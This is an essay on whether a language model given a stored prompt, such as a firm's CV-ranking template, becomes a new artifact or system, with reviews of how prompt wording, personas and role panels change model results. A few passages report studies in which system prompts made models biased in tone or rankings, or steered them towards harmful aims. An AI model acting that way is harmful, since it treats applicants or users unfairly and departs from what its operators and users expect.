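The table shows what each account implies for the CV example. Several of the verdicts are conditional, and they apply the theories to a case that most of these philosophers did not consider.

| What makes a thing the kind it is | Single request | Firm's template | Product for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development guided by use | No: nothing develops in response | Yes for the prompted system, if the firm revises the template to rank better; no for the base model | Yes for the prompted system, if the vendor improves it for ranking |
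| The maker's intention | No: the recruiter wants an answer, not a ranker | Yes, if the result largely works as the firm intended | Yes, on the same condition |
| Constitution in suitable circumstances | Probably not: ranking is a passing role | Unclear: "ranker" may name a new thing or a job | Probably: buyers already treat it as a thing in its own right |
| Proper function, including derived functions | No new ranker: the request has a purpose, but only for this conversation | Yes: the function comes from the firm's intention, and later from copying | Yes: copying strengthens the case |
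| Proper function by copying alone | No: ranking is only a system function | Not at first; yes once people keep and copy it because it ranks well | Yes, once copies spread because they rank well |
| Place in a use plan | No: nobody communicates a plan | Yes, if the firm can justify its belief that the plan works | Yes, on the same condition |

None of the accounts gives good grounds for saying that the single request creates a CV ranker, and all of them leave room for the product to be one. They differ on the firm's template. The request, the template and the product could all use the same wording. The verdicts change because people store, pass on, copy and revise that wording, which need not change what the model does with a given CV.

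### A model made to be prompted

There is a serious objection to comparing the adapting party to someone who finds a new use for an old tool. Developers of general-purpose models expect customers to write prompts, whereas the screwdriver's designers were not thinking about paint tins. Developers train their models to follow system prompts and sell customers the means to store them. An HR department that writes a template is therefore doing what the developer expected. In Houkes and Vermaas's terms, it is carrying out the developer's use plan, which is to write instructions and receive output that follows them. On this view, the department is using the model rather than repurposing it.

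The Play-Doh test seems to support the objection. Developers have post-trained models extensively to follow instructions, so that is now the models' purpose. Prompting a model for a new task would then not repurpose it, just as an accountant who types payroll formulas into a spreadsheet does not repurpose the spreadsheet.

Philosophers have tried a similar argument with Bell's telephone. If Bell intended a device for turning sound into electronic signals, that purpose covers both hearing aids and long-distance calls, so later users changed nothing. Koslicki calls this the generalisation strategy and objects that it misdescribes what Bell intended, since in the example he had hearing aids in mind and not signals in general. The objection is good in Bell's case but much weaker for a general-purpose model, whose developer did intend something that general.

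I think the objection is right about the base model. Prompting a chat assistant does not misuse it or make it a different kind of thing, so "repurposing" is a slightly misleading word. But the adapting party can still have made something new, because people often make one artifact by using another as its maker intended. A tax office that prints a form uses the paper as intended and also makes a form. Likewise, other people can rely on the accountant's payroll workbook, inherit it and find mistakes in it, which was not true of the blank spreadsheet.

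The objection also depends on a very general function, "responds to prompts", which doesn't specify users, a setting or a standard of success for the task. Suppose the ranker places a nurse with fewer of the required qualifications above one with more. The model still produced the ranking it was asked for, in the right format and with a justification. If its function is to do as the prompt asks, it is hard to say that anything went wrong. To call the result a failure, we need the narrower function of ranking applicants by their qualifications, which came from the adapting party.

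On Baker's definition, an artifact malfunctions when a competent operator tries to use it for its intended function, under the conditions it was designed for, and it fails to do what it physically could have done. A car without fuel has not malfunctioned, and neither has a computer used by a two-year-old. For a CV ranker, the competent operators are trained recruiters, and the conditions are complete CVs and jobs of the sort the template describes. If the intended function is only "responds to prompts", it is much less clear who the competent operator is or what conditions the design assumes.

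Rehak (2025) makes a related complaint in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, calling "general purpose" a misleading marketing term. A model will always give some response, but judging whether the response is useful requires knowledge of the context. Rehak's low opinion of what language models could do has held up poorly, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if a general-purpose model outperformed every recruiter, somebody would still have to decide what makes a good ranking, since one employer may want the person who will stay longest and another the best performer in the first year.

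A developer could correctly reply that a model can be judged on how well it follows instructions. If the template asks for a number and the model writes an essay, the model has failed at its general function. A developer who advertises a model for recruitment has also named a narrower use, which may matter legally as well as philosophically. But a model can follow every instruction in the template and still rank people badly, because the instructions were poor or the task was harder than their author realised.

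Both sides can therefore be right, but about different objects. The base model is still for following instructions, while the prompted system can be for ranking CVs, just as a hammer is for pounding although its steel is not.

### From a new kind to a duty to test

Even if the firm's template does make a new artifact, most of these accounts give no reason to think that anybody must now test it. On Baker's and Millikan's accounts, the ranker has a standard that it can fail to meet, but that doesn't mean anyone has a duty to check whether it does. The music recommender that Mao and colleagues found in an open-source project is as good a candidate for a new artifact as the CV ranker, yet a listener who gets a bad suggestion can skip the track.

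On Thomasson's account, a CV ranker exists only if the intention to make one largely succeeded, and we may need to test the prompted model to find out whether it did. In that case, the test would help establish whether there is a new artifact, so the existence of a new artifact cannot be the original reason for testing.

The use-plan account comes closest to imposing a duty to test, because it requires justification. A firm that calls its prompted system a CV ranker must be able to support its belief that the system can rank CVs, and the developer's test results on chemistry and cybersecurity will not support it. This requirement is attractive, but it is a condition for ascribing the function at all. On this account, a firm with no evidence would have no CV ranker. If the duty to test applied only to new artifacts, that firm would be exempt because it had no evidence.

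Hilpinen's three ways to evaluate an artifact are a better starting point. They test whether it turned out as its author intended, whether the intended kind of thing would suit a given purpose, and whether the actual thing suits that purpose. The CV ranker passes the first test if it follows the template and returns a ranked list with reasons, but it could do that and still fail the other two. The second test is whether ranking people by how well their CVs match a job description is a sensible way to find good employees. The third is whether this ranker, as it actually behaves, finds them.

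The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that the purpose in these questions can be any the artifact might serve, including ones its author never thought of. This is why the retailer needed new evidence for an unchanged tool when it began using the tool to rank accountants. Conversely, suppose a firm tests its template thoroughly and then sells it, unchanged and on the same model, to a competitor that hires for the same jobs from the same pool of applicants. The template may then count as a new artifact under some of the accounts, but most of the old evidence would still apply.

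The need for new evidence depends little on whether a new use makes a new artifact. Philosophers can disagree about whether an aspirin tablet taken daily to prevent blood clots is a new artifact, a new use of an old one or several things at once. None of them should accept aspirin's relief of headaches as evidence that a small daily dose prevents clots. Further evidence is needed because people will rely on the tablet to do something the earlier evidence did not cover, and they could come to harm if it fails.

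Some philosophers deny that artifacts exist. Baker describes Peter van Inwagen's view that the only concrete objects are living organisms and simples, which are things without parts. On this view there are no cars, only simples arranged in the shape of one, but a driver who accepts it still has as much reason as anyone else to check the brakes.

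## Is a model with a new prompt a different system?

Software is a closer comparison for the CV ranker than hammers or aspirin, and the closest case is an interpreter, a program that reads other programs, called scripts, and carries out their instructions. The same Python interpreter can run a payroll script and a chess script. Programmers would say that the interpreter hasn't changed and that payroll and chess are different programs. If a model is like an interpreter and a prompt is like a script, then a new prompt creates a new program on the same interpreter, which leaves little to dispute.

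### Prompts as scripts

The comparison between prompting and programming predates the chat assistants to which it is now applied. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) presented prompting as programming in natural language. In *AIOS Compiler*, Xu (2024) built a system that uses a language model as the interpreter for instructions written in structured English.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* that a prompt is a program if it accepts variable inputs and a model executes it within a software application. Their example is a meeting tool that takes a transcript and an attendee's name and returns that person's to-do list. A single conversation with ChatGPT about one error message does not qualify. By this definition, the firm's CV template is a program, but the recruiter's one-off question about six CVs is not.

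If a prompt is like a script, a model with a new prompt can be both the same model and a different program. But a model doesn't carry out a prompt the way a computer runs a script. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in detail. The rules of a programming language determine what a script should do, while no such rules define what "rank these candidates by suitability" should do. A script normally gives the same output for the same input, and a mistake in it usually produces an error message. A model can give different outputs for the same prompt, and it will usually answer a faulty prompt anyway. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 people who develop prompts and found that even those who had written dozens struggled to predict what a model would do with them.

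Models also don't reliably follow clear instructions. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, gave 14 models conversations containing one to three format rules, such as using certain keywords a set number of times. A program then checked whether the final reply obeyed all of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, obeyed every rule in 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, so all of them were possible. These rules are fussier than the ones in most templates, and newer models have come out since, so models should follow a template that asks for a score from 0 to 9 far more reliably. But an interpreter that skipped even one line of code in a hundred would still be too unreliable to run software such as payroll.

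*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports a failure that has no equivalent in an interpreter. Under prompts that pressured it, Gemini Flash-Lite could still recall its constraint after every turn, but by the fifth turn it failed to comply in 86.8% of runs. GPT-5.4's failure rate never exceeded 21.1%.

We can usually identify an ordinary program by its script, because any correct interpreter should run the script the same way. But the same CV-ranking template could produce a careful ranker on one model and a careless one on another, so we have to identify the ranker by the template and the model together.

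Some philosophers have argued that software cannot malfunction, because any failure not caused by hardware must be a design error. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, trace this view partly to the assumption that software's creators have "complete control", and they dispute that assumption. Even if it holds for ordinary code, it is plainly false of an HR department that writes a prompt template for somebody else's model.

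### Software that survives its updates

Even for ordinary software, identity depends on more than the text. Irmak's *Software Is an Abstract Artifact* argues that a piece of software is not a running process, a copy, its code or its algorithm (the abstract recipe that the code expresses). Switching off a computer doesn't destroy Windows 7, and neither does breaking a DVD that holds a copy. Firefox has different code for Windows and for Mac. Updates change the algorithm of Windows 7, but we still say that we have Windows 7. And if a programmer at a large company and a student independently came up with the same algorithm, they would have made two pieces of software.

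Irmak concludes that software resembles a musical work in that people create it at a particular time, it has no location, it can survive revision, and its identity depends on its history.

On this view, the CV ranker remains the same system when HR rewords the template, and two firms that happen to write identical templates for the same model have two separate rankers. Both conclusions match the way people talk, but a tester can't use them to work out which old results still hold.

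Irmak leaves open how much change a piece of software can survive, which is a problem when the changes are small and frequent. Suppose someone edits a CV ranker's prompt template slightly every day for a year, and by the end it screens for something else entirely. If each edit leaves the ranker the same, then the last template is still the original ranker, because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C). Otherwise, one of the small edits must have produced a different ranker. *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts*, by Angius and Primiero, describes the same difficulty for artifacts that gradually stop working. Their solution is to compare artifacts by their behaviour, as described in a formal specification, but no such specification exists for a prompted CV ranker.

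In *Towards an Ontology of Software*, Wang, Guarino and colleagues answer Irmak's open question by arguing that "software" covers several artifacts, each made out of the one below it and each with its own criterion of identity. They had ordinary code in mind, but we can extend their scheme to the CV ranker.

| Artifact | What fixes its identity | A change that would make a new one |
|---|---|---|
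| Code | The exact sequence of symbols | HR corrects a spelling mistake in the template |
| Program | The intended behaviour inside the computer | The template has the model score each requirement separately before ranking |
| Software system | The intended behaviour that users can observe | The ranker starts giving reasons for each place |
| Software product | The intended effects in the world | The firm wants people who will stay longest, not those who best match the advertisement |
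| Licensed product | The commitments between vendor and customer | Another employer buys a licence |

The distinction between a system and a product comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what software is meant to achieve. Wang and colleagues borrow a formula from it:

S ∧ W ⊨ R.

If the software behaves as specified (S) and certain assumptions about the world (W) hold, the required effects (R) follow. For the ranker, S might be that candidates who meet more of the listed requirements rank higher. W would include the assumptions that CVs are truthful and that the listed requirements predict good work, and R would be that the firm hires good people.

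This helps classify the tool that the retailer extended from shop jobs to accountancy. S stayed the same, but W now had to include assumptions about accountants. Wang and colleagues suggest that versions of Word for different countries may be different products because they rely on different assumptions about users' language skills. By the same reasoning, the retailer had the same software system but arguably a different product.

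### What belongs to the model?

AI laws distinguish "models" from "systems" and give different duties to the companies that provide each. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 records from academic databases, kept 37 studies, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

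Sun and colleagues then propose their own definitions for current neural networks. A model is a set of trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture, which specifies the calculations that use them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other components. A model alone is therefore never a system. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's rules, likewise states that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

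Sun and colleagues start with three criteria for deciding what belongs to the model. The element must be a core component that the system needs to produce outputs, its parameters must change during training, and they must usually stay fixed after deployment. They then simplify these to two: the element is a component of the system, and it consists of trained parameters. Architecture would fail the second, so they add it separately, arguing that parameters can't produce anything without a specification of how to use them.

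| Element | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| User's message | No | No | No |
| System prompt | No in the paper's tables, possibly in its text | No | No |
| Document store for retrieval | Yes, if built into the system | No | No |
| Temperature (a setting for how random the output is) | No | No | No |
| Input and output filters | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
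| LoRA adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the test, a prompt never creates a new model. Whether it creates a new system is less clear, because Sun and colleagues contradict themselves. They write in the text that a stored system prompt "can be a core component of the system", but state in two tables that it is not a component, in one case because it is an input to the model.

The contradiction affects what counts as a system but not what counts as a model, since a system prompt contains no trained parameters either way. If the stored prompt is a component, replacing it changes what the system is made of. If it is only an input, giving a chat assistant the CV template is like asking it another question, and the assistant and the ranker are the same system.

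Sun and colleagues' text supports treating a prompt as part of a system more convincingly than their tables do. They list system prompts among the components that companies bundle with a model, and in discussing AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot whose developers were convicted over its sexual content, they treat the altered system prompts as part of the system. Their definition of a system also includes its configuration, which fairly clearly covers a stored prompt. But even if the prompt is a component, not every edit to it necessarily creates a new system. Sun and colleagues say they do not settle how large a modification must be to create a new model, and their definitions leave the same question open for systems.

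### Input to what?

The confusion over system prompts goes back to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definition of an AI system closely resembles the EU's. Sun and colleagues trace how the OECD's terms changed. In 2019, the OECD described a system as having sensors, actuators and an "operational logic" that turned inputs into outputs. It defined a model separately, as a representation of the world outside the system. In 2022, it merged the operational logic and the model into a single "AI model". It also simplified its diagram by combining perception of the environment with the input data, so that inputs appeared to flow straight from the environment into the model. By 2024, its explanatory memorandum described a model both as a core component of a system and as an input-output function.

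The CV template is an input to the model but part of the ranker, because it is already in place when an applicant's CV arrives. A diagram with only one input arrow doesn't distinguish the model's inputs from the system's, which makes it easy to conclude that a system prompt must come from outside the system.

The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines an AI system as one that infers from "the input it receives" how to generate outputs. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that inputs come from outside the system and are not part of it. But in a post about the updated definition, the OECD explains that input can include knowledge, rules and code that people put into the system during development. A system prompt fits that description well, since the HR department writes the rules while developing the ranker and the model receives them with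 every request. Something can therefore be both an input and part of the system.

The Recommendation also lists adapting existing models to specific tasks as a phase of a system's life, alongside building models. This suggests that an HR department writing a ranking template is helping to develop a system as well as using one, although the drafters may have been thinking of fine-tuning.

### Counting systems

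If we count a stored prompt as part of a system, we need a reason not to count a user's message as well. A model processes both as text that comes before its answer. Once a user has sent one message, that message becomes part of the fixed text for the next, so the function applied to the next message is no longer f_s in the earlier notation. If every prompt made a new system, a recruiter who sent ten messages about one shortlist would have created ten systems.

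The number is large even if we count only stored prompts. Liang and colleagues cite a figure of more than 3 million custom versions of ChatGPT by January 2024.

Angius and Primiero point out that counting things of any kind requires a criterion of identity for that kind. To count the cats in a room, we have to be able to tell whether we have already counted a given cat. We can't tell from the description "text that somebody gave to a model" whether two systems are the same, so we need some further condition.

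Storage is an imperfect test of whether a prompt creates a new system. Requiring it excludes most passing messages and leaves something a tester can examine. But chat services also store old conversations, and nobody thinks reopening one recreates a system. The test can also exclude too much. A recruiter who types a memorized ranking prompt every morning affects applicants in the same way as one who uses a stored template.

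A test based on repeated use avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on where the prompt is stored. It is close to Liang and colleagues' requirement that a prompt should handle variable inputs. But the number of uses is a poor measure of what is at stake. An employee might use a prompt to correct commas 50 times a day, while an employer might use another in a single overnight run to reject 9,000 of 10,000 applicants. A rule that counted the first prompt as a new system but not the second would be hard to defend.

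A regulator might prefer to count only what one party supplies to another as a system, since sales leave records and customers often can't inspect what they bought. This clearly includes the vendor's ranker. It excludes the firm's own template, unless sharing it with colleagues counts as supplying it, in which case a recruiter who emails a prompt to a coworker has supplied a system. But applicants are in much the same position whether the employer bought the ranker or wrote it.

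Sun and colleagues suggest another limit. They see the key regulatory question as whether something is a separable or additional unit with "a distinct actor and a distinct locus of control". The HR department's template meets this test because the department can change it without the developer's permission, and the developer may never see it. Of the four limits, this one comes closest to explaining why anyone would want to count systems.

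Control alone doesn't exclude user messages, though, because users control what they type. The requirement that the unit be separable must exclude them, which brings back the question of what makes a unit. The limit also gives an odd result when the original developer writes the recruiting prompt and sells the ranker itself. No distinct actor is then involved, although the product could be identical to an outside vendor's. When employers can add their own criteria to a vendor's template, control is divided, and a tool with 200 customers might be one system or 200. It might also be 201, counting the vendor's tool and each customer's version, because Sun and colleagues allow one system to contain another.

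### Different counts for different purposes

None of these limits works for every case, perhaps because people count systems for different reasons. If so, the number of systems depends on the purpose of the count, and an evaluator and a court could count the same ranker differently without either being wrong. Wang and colleagues' account already allows for this, since they count one software product called Word for PC but as many licensed products as there are customers.

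An evaluator wants to know whether old results still hold, so the evaluator should treat two rankers as different systems whenever they differ in a way that could affect the results. A new version of the base model under the same template would count as a different system, and one reworded sentence in the template might too. If two hundred employers use the same ranker without changes, for the same kinds of job, the evaluator could treat their rankers as one system. A court deciding who must compensate a rejected applicant has reason to consider those employers separately, because each chose to use the ranker and may have used it differently. The court would care less about the reworded sentence, unless that sentence caused the rejection.

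Courts have long drawn such lines to suit the dispute in front of them. Irmak describes a 1990 case in which a federal court in Boston held that copyright covered more than a program's literal code, and that the spreadsheet program VP-Planner infringed the copyright in the user interface of Lotus 1-2-3. Irmak takes this as evidence that a program's identity includes how it looks and feels to users. A more modest reading is that look and feel mattered because the dispute was about copying. In a dispute over wrong totals, a court would presumably care more about the program's arithmetic.

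One objection is that if the number of systems depends on the purpose, people can count inconsistently by choosing the purpose that suits them. A vendor could sell its applicant-ranking tool as a new product, then describe it as the developer's model with a one-page prompt when a rejected applicant complains. Sun and colleagues warn that unclear boundaries lead to misallocated obligations, duplicated compliance work and gaps in enforcement.

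Part of the objection has a good answer: it is not inconsistent to count the same things in two ways. A library with three copies of one novel has three books and one title. The vendor's mistake is to switch from one way of counting to the other in the middle of an argument about one sale.

The answer is weaker when a law uses the word "system" to decide both what needs testing and who must test it. The law then needs one way of counting systems for both purposes, and a boundary that suits the tester may leave the wrong party responsible. Sun and colleagues accept that companies may draw their own boundaries by contract, as long as an identifiable party bears each obligation. They also support a proposal that providers of new models state in their documentation where they think the model's boundaries are. A vendor could do the same for its ranker by recording the model version, template,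 settings and filters. An evaluator and a judge might still count the systems differently, but the vendor would find it harder to change its own count later.

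## How much do results change when only the prompt changes?

Rewording a prompt sometimes changes a model's results, as evaluators assume when they treat every reworded template as a different system. In experiments that kept the model fixed, changing the prompt moved accuracy by anything from no measurable amount to 76 percentage points. The largest differences come from older models and from changes that don't affect meaning, such as punctuation. But there is some evidence that larger models respond more strongly than smaller ones to changes in what the prompt asks for.

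### Colons, capitals and line breaks

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the features of a prompt that a human reader would ignore, such as spacing, capitalization and the separator between a label and its text. On the worst-affected of many tasks, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by 76 points between two formats. The median difference across tasks was about 7.5 points, still larger than the gap between many competing models.

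Other early studies changed the prompt's wording instead. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews one that covered 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. Paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking, so a firm that compared two models using only one wording could have bought the wrong model. In another study, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best, although the prompts were meant to be equivalent.

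Those models are outdated, but newer ones show the same effect. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, for instance from a comma to a line break. Scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, rose or fell by as much as 23%. Any of the models could rank first with the right choice of separator.

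*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) helps to explain such swings. It tested four models on seven tasks, with each question in five different "wrappers", which are sets of instructions about the form of the answer. It padded the prompts to the same number of characters, so that length would not confuse the comparison, and collected 140,000 outputs. Its index is the gap between the best and the worst wrapper w for a given model,

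FSI = max A(w) − min A(w),

where A(w) is accuracy under that wrapper. The index differed sharply from model to model. Much of the difference in accuracy followed a second quantity, the share of answers that the scoring program could read.

Suppose a model picks the right answer 80% of the time with each of two prompts. With the second prompt, it adds a friendly sentence to half its answers, and the scoring program rejects those. Its measured accuracy drops to 40%, even though it picks the right answer just as often.

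Whether that drop matters depends on who or what reads the answers. A recruiter who sees "I'd give this candidate a 7" will understand it. But if the firm's software expects a bare digit and records a blank instead, the applicant may be left off the shortlist. A firm can't learn from a benchmark which of these cases applies to its own ranker.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

The evidence mostly suggests that larger and post-trained models are less sensitive to changes in a prompt's wording and format. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell systematically as models within a series got larger, and that post-trained models were less sensitive than the same models before post-training. Adding a single worked example to the prompt also reduced sensitivity substantially, so a firm that uses a model to score CVs might benefit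 from including one scored CV. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, were generally more sensitive than ordinary models from the same family.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which researchers wrote the same system prompts as plain text and in three structured formats. No format was best in every case. GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to the choice of format, but its results still varied.

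The single-character study, however, found no improvement with scale, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, stresses that the effects Sclar and colleagues measured persisted in larger models, with more examples in the prompt, and after instruction training. Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because sensitivity can fall and still be too large to ignore. The studies also changed different features of the prompt, and a model could become less sensitive to paraphrasing while remaining sensitive to unusual separators.

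Castleman and colleagues got similar scores from three hiring prompts. This is the most relevant evidence for the CV ranker, but similar averages can hide changes in individual answers. If two templates each rank 96 out of 100 pairs of candidates correctly, they may get the same four pairs wrong or four different pairs each, and the difference matters to the applicants concerned. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes two measures, sensitivity and consistency, that researchers developed because accuracy alone misses such changes.

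Stable results can also be a bad sign. The single-character paper cites a 2022 finding that models could still perform well when their instructions were nonsense. A ranker that returned the same order whether the template asked for a nurse or an accountant would be useless, even though it would be extremely robust to changes in the prompt.

### Telling the model who the user is

A system prompt often describes the people the model will talk to. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) measured how such descriptions affect six commercial models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The study used 50 descriptions, such as "a Christian", "a nationalist" or "a union leader", based mainly on the categories that European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. In one condition, the system prompt told the model that it was talking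 to such a person. In another, the system prompt was neutral and the user gave the description, for example by saying "I am a Christian".

In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about every one of the 50 groups for every one of the 50 audiences. A separate program scored how negative each text was. If sᵢⱼ is the score when audience i asks about group j, the spread for that group is

Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ.

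If a model described centrists in the same tone to everyone, its spread for centrists would be zero. Neumann and colleagues averaged the spread over all 50 groups, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
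| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

Five of the six models varied their tone more when the description of the user was in the system prompt than when it came from the user, and in each pair of models the larger one showed the larger difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When a user claimed to be a nationalist, it explained that centrists draw on ideas from both sides.

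The paper attributes this to the description's position, but the two conditions also differed in wording. The system prompt included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. A model that wrote like a nationalist in the first condition may have been following that instruction. This weakens the claim about position, but it hardly weakens the evidence that one stored sentence can change a model's tone on subjects the sentence doesn't mention.

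Larger models may be less sensitive to format yet more affected by a system prompt because they are better at ignoring details that carry no meaning and acting on those that do. If so, as models improve, typing errors in a template will affect results less and bad instructions will affect them more. Six models, three of them large, are too few to establish this.

The second experiment tested the models' decisions. In each of 40 scenarios, covering areas such as health care, financial services and disaster response, a model ranked four cases by priority. The user's identity had no bearing on the right order. Neumann and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

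In an organ transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, B, C, D when the user message said the user was Black, and A, C, B, D when the system prompt said so. The two rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs of patients and disagree on one, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. With the description in the system prompt, the model also answered in an imitation of Black American speech. Across the scenarios, every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku moved further from its neutral baseline ranking when explicit descriptions were in the system prompt than when they were in the user message, though often not by much.

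None of the scenarios involved hiring, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all replaced these models. The results can't show whether a line such as "You assist recruiters at a Catholic school" would affect a firm's shortlists, but they are a reason for the firm to compare shortlists with and without that line.

### Giving the model a role

Many prompt templates begin by giving the model a role. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps by putting 162 roles, from family members to professional experts, into the system prompts of models from four families and asking 2,410 factual questions. On the whole, the models did no better with a role than without one. Picking the best role for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy considerably, but attempts to predict the best role often did no better than picking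 at random.

Giving a model a role can also make its reasoning worse. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) told models to adopt 19 personas defined by traits such as religion, race or disability, and gave them 24 sets of reasoning problems whose answers did not depend on who was solving them. With GPT-3.5, 80% of the personas showed bias, meaning the model reasoned worse as some kinds of person than as others. GPT-4 Turbo did better, but 42% of its personas still showed bias.

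A party adapting a model can produce this effect unintentionally. In the *Position is Power* experiments, models, especially the smaller ones, sometimes responded as if the description of the user applied to them. For example, when the prompt described a user with a chronic condition, they began their answers as if they had one.

These were older models, and factual quizzes are a poor proxy for tasks where the assigned role also sets the tone, audience and level of detail. For example, a model prompted to act as an expert recruiter may well write better rejection letters.

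### One model as five doctors

Roles seem to do more when each comes with a procedure. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses the tests that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After debating, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

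The team tried this on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case opened with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model held the full file and revealed further findings only when asked, and a third judged the final diagnosis. For comparison, the team ran the same models with a short prompt telling them to order tests, ask questions and give a diagnosis. A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026, and DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) reports the comparison for GPT-5 from the authors' manuscript.

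| Model and set-up | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3, short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3, panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3, panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5, short prompt | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5, panel | 83.2% | $5,430 |

With o3, the single panel got about ten more of the 304 cases correct, a gain that was not statistically significant. It also lowered costs by about 40%, which was statistically significant. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy could conclude that the new instructions had changed very little, even though the system would be different for a hospital paying for the tests.

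In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. With the short prompt, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel raised the possibility of a toxin in its first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies, and weaker models gained the most. Nori and colleagues suggest that the panel's structure makes up for things weaker models fail to do, such as considering more than one diagnosis at a time. A hospital that measured the panel's benefit on one model therefore couldn't assume the same benefit after upgrading to another.

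In the public comparison with physicians, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports 83% for MAI-DxO on the difficult cases and 36% for generalists who could look things up. But GPT-5 reached 78.9% with the short prompt, so about nine-tenths of the 47-point gap came from the model and the rest from the panel.

MAI-DxO changes more than the prompt, but the model's weights stay the same. Software runs the debate, the budget version uses a separate call to the model to estimate costs, and the combined version runs several panels before another panel picks the best diagnosis. To check that it had not just tuned the panel to familiar cases, the team kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until the design was final. The advantage held up on those cases.

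The original cases came from a series that selects difficult cases, and none of the patients was healthy or had a trivial complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often the panel would diagnose a disease in someone who didn't have one. The *Science* version added 325 emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored about 80% and physicians 47%. These cases are closer to everyday medicine but still simulated, and a clinic would also need to know how the system performs when real patients forget, exaggerate or leave.

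### Refusals and an operator's instructions

Prompts can affect a model's safety as well as its accuracy. Whoever deploys a model, often called the operator, can use the system prompt to tell it what to refuse. Anthropic found that safety instructions improved how its chat service handled harmful requests. Neumann and colleagues later reviewed 287 papers and found mixed results. In some studies, explicitly stated values reduced unsafe outputs, while in others, system prompts introduced bias or steered a model towards harmful aims. Several studies suggest that models follow values their developers trained into them, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values someone else writes into a prompt.

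The review sorts claims and doesn't pool measurements, so it can't show how large these effects are. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured one kind of refusal, which is whether a model declines questions outside its assigned job. They used system prompts to assign specific jobs to 20 open-weight models, then asked questions both within and outside those jobs. To score well, a model had to answer the questions within its job and decline the others. The two strongest models, from Mistral and Qwen, scored about 80% and 78%, while Llama-3 models scored about 24%.

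Further prompting closed part of the gap. Adding a reminder to follow the system prompt raised Llama-3.3 70B's score for keeping to its assigned job by 41%, with no change to the weights. These tests covered open-weight models from 2025. They looked at off-topic answers, such as a CV ranker writing a poem, which are usually a nuisance rather than a danger. They did not cover answers that create legal problems, such as a CV ranker guessing which applicants are pregnant.

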